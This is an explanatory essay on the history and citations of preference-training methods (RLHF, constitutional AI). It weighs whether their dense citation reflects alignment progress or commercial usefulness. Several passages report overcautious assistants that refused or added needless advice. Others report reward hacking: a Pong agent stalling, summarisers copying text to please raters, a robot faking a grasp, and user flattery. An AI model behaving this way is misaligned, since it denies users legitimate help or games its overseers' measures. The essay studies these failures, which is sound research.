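# Preference-training methods and their citations: alignment progress, commercial usefulness and field maturity

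## What preference training is and why its citations matter

Preference training methods train an AI model on judgements of which of its outputs is better. A person, or sometimes another model, compares two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the one chosen. The best-known line of these methods starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 and continues with constitutional AI (2022) and direct preference optimization, or DPO (2023), which has many variants.

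Papers on preference training cite one another heavily, and each new method tends to reuse parts of an older one. This may be a sign of progress in AI alignment, since mature sciences also build on earlier work. It may also reflect commercial usefulness, because these methods made chatbots that people pay for, and a popular product technique would collect citations too.

### From predicting text to following instructions

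Given the start of a passage, a language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process produces a whole reply. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a large body of writing. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the size of this body at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model nearly all of its knowledge.

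Pretraining produces a model that continues text and does little else. Lambert, who has trained several openly released models, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered the implied question in two sentences and stopped.

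That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with demonstrations, in which people write good replies to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Preference training commonly follows. Since about 2025, developers have put increasing effort into another kind of post-training, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. They still use preference training for everything that a program can't check.

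Comparisons are useful because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, let alone defined in a formula. A common example is a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in early 2022, might respond with more phrases of the same sort. Such a request may well appear in a list of similar ones on a web page, so this response is a reasonable prediction of text but useless as a reply. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task the user wants.

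Lambert uses the same request to show what a comparison looks like. In one answer, the Apollo program culminates in a successful lunar landing, and astronauts then collect samples. In the other, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around on the Moon and come home safely. Both are accurate, but almost anyone would choose the second for a six-year-old, without needing a rule for what suits that age. In RLHF, developers use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs numerically, and then train the main model to score well.

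### Alignment and capabilities

A model's capabilities are what it is able to do, whatever it is trying to do. Alignment concerns whether it does what people want. Progress in alignment means getting better at making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including where people cannot easily check the result. A model can improve in one without improving in the other. For example, learning organic chemistry makes a model more capable but not necessarily better aligned, and a model that stops bluffing about chemistry becomes better aligned even if it learns no more of the subject.

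Alignment progress and commercial usefulness are hard to separate when a model is trained to follow instructions. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on demonstrations and human preferences, the default on its paid service. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that hired judges preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The judges also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

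OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced these models, presents the change as alignment. GPT-3 had learned to predict internet text, but its users wanted it to do tasks, and the new training brought the model closer to what they wanted. That description is fair, but OpenAI also described the training in the announcement as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had and that users struggled to reach through careful prompting. OpenAI reasoned that the training could not have taught the model much that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining.

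The distinction between alignment and capability hardly matters to a customer. Ouyang and colleagues mention that GPT-3 could summarise computer code if the prompt was careful enough, while InstructGPT did it on request. The same training run can correctly be recorded as a gain in alignment, because the model does more of what its user intends, or as a gain in capability, because people can now get more done with it.

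Other definitions would separate alignment progress from commercial usefulness more sharply. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from alignment research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by hostile users or in unfamiliar conditions. By that standard, an 85% preference rate is weak evidence, because the failures are what count. Better alignment with the user can also make other people less safe. OpenAI itself warned that a model trained to follow instructions may become easier to misuse when the instructions are harmful.

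The overlap between alignment and capabilities in practice can partly be measured. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier and combined their results on standard capability tests into a single score for each model. This score had a correlation of 78.7% with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions judged by a language model, and 62.1% with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. Both are popular tests of human preference. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the preference tests behaved much like two more capability tests. Other aspects of safety look more independent of capabilities. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, treats an agent's skill in using tools as largely separate from whether it obeys malicious instructions planted in its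 input.

### Citation networks and citation density

A citation network maps a literature by drawing each paper as a point and each citation as a line from the citing paper to the cited one. Papers that share many lines form clusters, which often correspond to research topics. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used such a map to look for AI safety research within the wider scientific literature. They picked out candidate clusters by keyword, read titles and abstracts, and ended with eight clusters containing 15,197 papers. Three of the eight concerned reward learning, which includes preference training. In reward learning, a model learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it.

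Each of these clusters contained some papers that Toner and Acharya would not have classed as safety research, and they expected other relevant papers to be elsewhere, for instance among ordinary work on reinforcement learning. A citation map shows only the links between papers, so someone still has to decide which papers are about alignment.

Citation density puts a number on how tightly a set of papers hangs together. It is the share of possible citation links among them that actually exist. Since a paper can normally cite only papers older than itself, a set of $n$ papers allows at most

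$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

links. Ten papers allow 45. If 36 of those citations exist, the density is 36/45, or 0.8. Ten papers drawn at random from all of computer science would probably score close to zero. The number depends heavily on who chooses the set, because ten landmark papers on one topic will nearly always look denser than two hundred lesser ones on the same topic.

Density also doesn't reflect why one paper cites another, because every citation is a single line in the network. Ouyang and colleagues say their method follows two earlier projects, by Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), which had applied RLHF to continuing text in a given style and to summarising. This is technical building, which means reusing or modifying a component of earlier work. The same paper also cites several studies as evidence that language models produce biased or toxic text.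 Those citations explain why the problem matters, but nothing in InstructGPT's design comes from them.

### S-shaped returns

Citation density interests people outside the study of science mainly because it seems relevant to predicting how much more a field will discover if it gets more money.

One common answer is an S-shaped curve of results against effort. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, trace the idea to the consultant Richard Foster, who described it for new technologies in 1986. The curve is nearly flat at first because people are experimenting and running into dead ends. It rises sharply as they apply what they have learned, then flattens as the technology nears its limits.

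*A cause can be too neglected* (Šimčikas, 2020), an essay about choosing charitable causes, offers an everyday explanation for the flat beginning. People who take up a problem nobody has worked on have no earlier knowledge to draw on and no mentors, and every employee is a beginner. One commenter placed AI research at the far left of the curve, arguing that nobody was yet building a dangerous system and so "all research papers do is inform more research papers". A citation network records how papers inform later ones.

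There is some evidence of increasing returns in science itself. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* used a survey of German research groups in three fields and found that, over some ranges, output rose faster than inputs. But that result concerns the size of a group, not the age of a field.

The shape of the curve can change where a funder should give. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good, start by assuming diminishing returns, so that the next dollar achieves most where the fewest dollars have gone. Feng, writing on the movement's online forum, objects that this assumption fails on an S-shaped curve, which Feng divides into lag, growth and maturity phases. Solar power is one of Feng's examples. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy, most of it solar, in the first half of 2025, yet solar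 supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more money for solar makes the earlier money more valuable, even if the field looks crowded.

Alignment research poses the same problem for the people who pay for it. If the field is still in its lag phase, a funder should expect years of groundwork with little to show, and a small grant may achieve almost nothing. In the growth phase an extra researcher has a stock of working methods to start from, and the case for spending is at its strongest. Late on the curve, the money would do more in some other line of work. (A "mature" field in the sense that concerns the rest of this discussion is one whose researchers share problems, methods and standards, so that new results rest on settled old ones. A field might reach that state well before its returns begin to fall.)

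The number of papers mostly reflects effort, the horizontal axis of the graph, so it is not enough to establish how mature the field is. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found that output on two major platforms had risen from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, but they still described the field as young and short of unifying paradigms.

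The curve is not fixed in advance either. Gans and colleagues compare two electric-car companies that both used lithium-ion batteries. Better Place rushed to market with existing batteries, sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla spent longer improving the technology and came to lead the market. Gans and colleagues argue that a company's curve depends on how long it explores before it starts to exploit. The same could be true of a research field that finds customers early.

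### The inference and its rival

Surveys of alignment research often tell the history of preference training as a story of steady progress. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, call RLHF the practical breakthrough. In their telling, constitutional AI then reduced the need for human judges, and DPO removed the reinforcement learning. Someone who accepts this history, and who notices how thoroughly the papers cite one another, can reason as follows:

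1. Papers on preference training cite one another densely.
2. Dense citation reflects technical building: researchers cite earlier papers because they reuse or modify what is in them.
3. What they are building is alignment knowledge.
4. So alignment research is maturing.

Each step needs its own support. Counting citations can establish the first. The second depends on why researchers cite a paper, which a count doesn't show. The third depends on what the methods achieve, and InstructGPT has already shown that one result can look like two kinds of progress. The fourth generalizes from one line of work to a whole field, much of which, such as the study of what goes on inside models, has little to do with preference training.

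The rival explanation is that commercial usefulness produces the same pattern. A method is commercially useful if it makes a product more attractive or cheaper to build. Suppose a company finds that preference training makes its model more pleasant to use. Competitors copy the method, their engineers look for cheaper versions, academics study the widely used versions, and all of them cite the same few early papers. This produces a dense citation network in which many papers really do build on earlier technical work, and it would look much the same if nobody involved cared about alignment. People who favour this explanation can therefore accept the first two steps of the argument and reject the third.

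Ren and colleagues describe one form of this suspicion, called "business alignment". According to this argument, the preferences are mostly about tasks such as completing code, summarising and copy editing, so a model that satisfies them has become good at office work. They consider it one of several intuitive arguments, for and against alignment research, that are too unreliable to decide the matter.

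Alignment researchers have described how commercial pressure could influence which of their methods are adopted. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that techniques which make models worse at tasks people care about are less likely to be adopted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly says that developers are more likely to use safety techniques that are simple to add and reduce capabilities only slightly. A method that meets these conditions may still be a real advance in alignment, but it will also attract follow-up papers because people use it.

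Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If researchers are accumulating alignment knowledge, later methods should give people more control over models where a customer would never notice the difference, especially where nobody can easily check the model's work. If commercial usefulness is the main explanation, follow-up papers should focus on methods that are cheap to run and please users, and far fewer should address problems that no customer pays to solve.

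## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2022

RLHF reached its standard form in early 2022 with InstructGPT, which combined demonstrations, comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Most later methods are easiest to describe as changes to that form. Researchers, most of them at OpenAI, had already worked out nearly all of the InstructGPT method in three earlier papers.

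### How the method works

Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. They then trained GPT-3 to predict the contractors' replies token by token, just as in pretraining on web pages. The resulting supervised model at least attempts the task, and the later stages start from it.

Next, the contractors ranked four to nine replies for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves time because putting $K$ replies in order gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four replies and 36 for nine.

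To make a reward model, developers take a language model and swap its last layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next token, for one that outputs a single number. A comparison doesn't fix what that number should be, since it establishes only that one reply beat another. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

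$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

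The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2, so a single score means nothing until someone chooses a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also assumes that all the judges are estimating one underlying quality. If half of them prefer A and half prefer B because they want different things, the loss is lowest when both replies have the same score, and the reward model keeps no record of the disagreement. Disagreement was common among the InstructGPT contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

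In the last stage the main model, which specialists call the policy, writes replies to another 31,000 prompts. No person judges them. The reward model scores each reply, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. With no other constraint, the model could drift towards any text that happens to score highly, including nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. The quantity to maximise is

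$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the supervised model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Take a reply with a score of 1.2 that the new model is 20 times as likely to write as the supervised model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the reply counts for 0.9. The average of this logarithm over all the new model's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

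The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form. The probability of each reply should be proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so the ideal model keeps the supervised model's habits and tilts them towards high scores, more steeply when $\beta$ is small. DPO later started from this formula.

### What PPO does

Nobody can compute the ideal model directly, because there are too many possible replies. Since 2019, researchers in this line of work have approximated it step by step with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced this algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

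PPO works on batches of samples. For each token in a batch it estimates an advantage, which is how much better things turned out than a separate network, the value function, had predicted. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The trouble is that a batch is good evidence only about the model that produced it, and one long step on the strength of a single batch can wreck the model. PPO limits the step. If $q$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

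$$\min\big(qA,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $q$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns credit for becoming up to 1.2 times as likely and nothing for going further. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the step, the average was −0.39.

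PPO limits how far each update moves the model, while the KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original supervised model over the whole run. RLHF is cumbersome partly because it requires four networks: the model in training, an unchanged copy of the supervised model, the reward model and the value function.

### Robots, games and summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't easily define or demonstrate it. They cite a long line of earlier attempts to learn from comparisons, which mostly dealt with small problems or depended on hand-designed features. Their contribution was to make the idea work with large neural networks, using little enough human time to be practical.

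Human judges watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's predictions. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents that had access to the true reward. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results varied. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat a standard one because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

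In a side experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. Its reward model had captured only part of the true reward, a problem that RLHF researchers have had to deal with ever since. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

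Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They kept the learned reward model, asked judges to pick the best of four continuations instead of the better of two clips, and replaced the earlier reinforcement learning algorithms with PPO. They also added the KL penalty from outside this line of work, crediting Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to generate music and dialogue.

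The method needed very little data for simple changes of style. After 5,000 comparisons, judges preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when they wanted cheerful text and 86% when they wanted vivid description. Summarization was harder, though after 60,000 comparisons judges preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues took these results as a warning because the model was mostly copying. It lifted whole sentences from the source in 71% of its Reddit summaries and 98% of its news summaries. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a contractor in a hurry can check them quickly, so the model had learned to satisfy the contractors' checks without quite producing what the researchers meant by a good summary.

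A programming error in the same project flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the model to produce text that would get the lowest ratings. The error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. Judges had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to fix the mismatch between judges and researchers. Ziegler and colleagues had found that collecting comparisons continuously during training made quality hard to monitor, and had recommended collecting them in batches. Stiennon and colleagues did so, and also wrote detailed instructions, answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Contractors eventually agreed with the researchers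 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) started every run from a model that had learned from demonstrations, which Ziegler and colleagues had tried only as one option, and gave PPO's value function its own separate network. They released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. Length explains some of this, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rates by about 5 percentage points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter model was still preferred about 65% of the time.

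### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Ouyang and colleagues reused almost all of this pipeline but extended the task from summaries to anything a customer might type. They also introduced rankings of four to nine replies. RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Their one change to the objective was to mix some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning, which removed most of this loss and worked better than increasing the KL penalty.

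In the main InstructGPT comparison, contractors judged every model's replies against those of the same 175-billion-parameter supervised model. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT won more often than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did. This doesn't show that the smaller model knew more, because GPT-3 did worse largely because it often failed to attempt the task. When the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the largest InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. The mix of requests also mattered, since about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where following the request counts for a lot.

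Ouyang and colleagues also argued that, because this training cost so little compared with pretraining, aligning existing models was at that point a more cost-effective way to serve their customers' requests than training larger ones. A company with no interest in alignment could have followed the same advice for purely commercial reasons.

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic published a similar method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They followed the reinforcement learning recipe of Stiennon and colleagues and cited InstructGPT mainly to list the differences, so the two projects are closer to parallel efforts than to an original and its successor. Bai and colleagues had no separate stage of training on human demonstrations. They started from a 52-billion-parameter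 model that they had trained to behave as if its prompt always contained example conversations with a good assistant.

The main innovation of "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) was to collect two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, contractors asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The two goals conflicted so sharply that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

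Early models from the project were too cautious and would recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data. Refusing is easy to learn, and because contractors always picked the worse reply, the data contained examples of what to avoid but few of how to handle a harmful request well. Using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

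They also revisited when to collect comparisons. For about five weeks, they retrained their models roughly weekly and gave the new versions to contractors to judge. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, contractors preferred a model trained partly on these newer comparisons to one trained only on the first round of comparisons.

After RLHF, small models did worse on standard tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when they had to answer without examples in the prompt. Bai and colleagues saw little reason to deploy a model without this training, since aligned models would probably also be easier to use. It is still disputed whether making models more useful in this way was good for safety.

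| Paper | Inherited components | New components |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Learning from comparisons on small problems; Bradley–Terry model | Reward model and agent both built from large neural networks |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Reward model learned from comparisons; PPO and KL penalty from other fields | Application to a pretrained language model |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Language-model reward model, PPO, KL penalty | Supervised start as standard; batches of comparisons; separate value network |
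| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Nearly the whole summarisation pipeline | Customers' prompts of all kinds; rankings; next-token prediction mixed in |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Reward model, PPO and KL penalty from the summarisation work | Separate harmlessness data; weekly retraining |

These papers build on each other technically, and a fairly small group of researchers wrote them. Paul Christiano co-wrote the first four, and Dario Amodei co-wrote all but the InstructGPT paper, so some of the citations are self-citations.

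### Over-optimising the reward model

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model measures what people prefer, and reinforcement learning turns that measure into a target.

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to rate the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that they were still improving. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

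Human judgements cost too much for anyone to map this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy as hard as they liked and measure the gold score without paying for human judgements.

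They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks its favourite. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty) describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the proxy and the method. If, for illustration, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 replies, and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data for up to 1,000 replies and found that it also predicted results well for up to 60,000.

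Larger proxies lost their gains more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance, but more data helped beyond that point. Surprisingly, a larger main model did not over-optimise any more than a smaller one.

These experiments cast doubt on the value of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty did little more than stop the run early. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Bai and colleagues had independently set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had considered it essential for keeping text coherent. Researchers had thus kept using the penalty for three years without settling how much it contributed, which is some evidence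 that the field was not yet mature in 2022.

Collecting fresh comparisons looks like better protection. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. This result fits the endless Pong rally in 2017 and the benefit of weekly retraining in 2022. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

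The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so it leaves out the error real judges make when they choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human comparisons to look as if it were grasping a ball. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this error, and the same weakness underlies several later failures of preference training, such as flattering the user.

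### Debate and amplification

RLHF's developers intended it as a first step toward overseeing AI systems whose work people can't judge without help. Ziegler and colleagues named amplification and debate among the methods it could lead to. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block for both.

Amplification gives the human judge help from the model being trained. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed building up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. Someone assessing a long technical report, for example, could split the job into smaller questions, give these to the current model and combine the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version as a loop in which a person answers questions with the model's help, the model learns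 to imitate their joint answers, and the person starts again with the improved model.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The verdict can serve as a training signal when the judge could not reliably compare the answers unaided. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed the method and analysed it with judges who had limited ability but made no mistakes. It left open whether debate would work with real people.

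There is now some evidence that debate can help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time when relying on their prior beliefs and 57.6% after a debate. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer produced no such gain. A weighted vote among several judges raised human accuracy to 65.3%, but no way of combining verdicts significantly helped when the judges were language models. This seriously limits debate's use in training, where developers would want far more verdicts than people can supply.

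## Constitutional AI and feedback from models

RLHF takes tens of thousands of human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of these with judgements from a language model. They wrote a short list of principles and had the model use it to decide which of two replies was less harmful. They called the list a constitution, partly to make the point that anyone who develops a general AI system has to choose some principles for it, even if nobody writes them down.

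Anthropic also wanted to correct the over-caution of the assistant it had trained earlier that year. When asked about the best career path for a woman, that assistant only apologized for being unable to respond.

### One prompt through both stages

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it tends to assist with whatever people ask. In the paper's example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack.

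In the first stage, the model edits this reply. The researchers add a fixed instruction to the conversation, asking how the reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. In its critique, the model says that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model produces a reply that advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The rewritten reply has the same form as the original, so the researchers can repeat the process. They did this four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 pairs of instructions at random each time.

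The researchers then discarded the instructions and critiques, and trained a fresh pretrained model on the prompts and their revised replies. Of the 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, people wrote 42,496 and a model generated the rest. The researchers also mixed in ordinary helpful replies to keep the new model useful.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to the wifi question for comparison. Suppose both decline, but reply A suggests asking the neighbour for the password and reply B lectures the user about theft. A separate "feedback model", usually one that has only been pretrained, receives the conversation, both replies and one principle drawn from a second list of 16. One principle is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give, and another mentions Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi.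 The choice is presented as a multiple-choice question, and the researchers record the probability the feedback model gives to A and to B.

These probabilities become the label. If the feedback model gives A 80% and B 20%, the reward model's loss on this pair is

$$-\big[\,0.8\ln P(A \succ B) + 0.2\ln\big(1-P(A \succ B)\big)\big]$$

where $P(A \succ B)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability from RLHF. The loss is lowest when that probability is 0.8, which means that A's score should exceed B's by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A human label records only that A won, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai and colleagues found that the graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

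In some runs the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. This made it better at picking the right reply, but its probabilities were then usually close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target difference between the scores of any two replies to $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

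The researchers then trained one reward model on the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. During reinforcement learning, that reward model scores the model's new replies, including those to the wifi question.

### What the method keeps from RLHF

Constitutional AI replaces people in one job, judging harmlessness. The reward model and the reinforcement learning are unchanged, and so is the KL penalty, because all the runs reused the settings of Anthropic's earlier assistant. People still judged helpfulness and wrote many of the prompts, and the researchers chose the principles themselves, in a way they admit was fairly ad hoc.

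This is a clear case of technical building, because most of the new system is the old one with different labels. The team is also building on its own work, since Yuntao Bai is the first author of both papers and the new one reuses Anthropic's comparison data and training method.

### Results for helpfulness and harmlessness

Before training anything, Bai and colleagues checked whether language models could recognise the better of two replies. Models already scored well over 90% on an existing set of 221 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so they wrote 217 harder ones. On the combined 438, the largest models came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, provided the language models reasoned step by step first.

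Crowdworkers tested the finished models in open-ended conversations, choosing the reply they preferred from two models at each turn. The researchers converted 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo scores. The model from the first stage alone was less helpful than either RLHF model. It was more harmless than the RLHF model trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than the one also trained on human harmlessness labels. After the second stage, the constitutional model was more harmless than all three. The paper's graphs show that models trained with AI feedback are less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. In a later summary, Anthropic (2023) called this a win-win.

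Some of the advantage probably comes from a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. They were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the human labels used to train the RLHF assistant predated that instruction and had often rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it lowered the RLHF assistant's scores. They also used a second measure, a model trained to predict people's ratings of how harmful a conversation was, from 0 to 4. By that measure, both the RLHF assistant and the constitutional models became steadily less harmful during training. There is good evidence that the new method produced a harmless assistant that still engaged with difficult questions. The evidence that a model's labels were better than people's is weaker, because new human labels collected under the new instruction might have done as well.

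The written critiques mattered less than the design suggests. They were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were usually less harmful, and for large models skipping the critique made little difference. In one example about shoplifting, the first revision already fixed the reply by advising against theft and suggesting food banks. The fourth-round critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but when a mistaken critique is followed by a good revision, the critique is a poor guide to why the answer changed.

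Over-optimisation also recurred. Models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive replies seemed to help. Fixing a similar problem in RLHF would have required new instructions for contractors and another round of data collection.

### A direct test of AI labels against human labels

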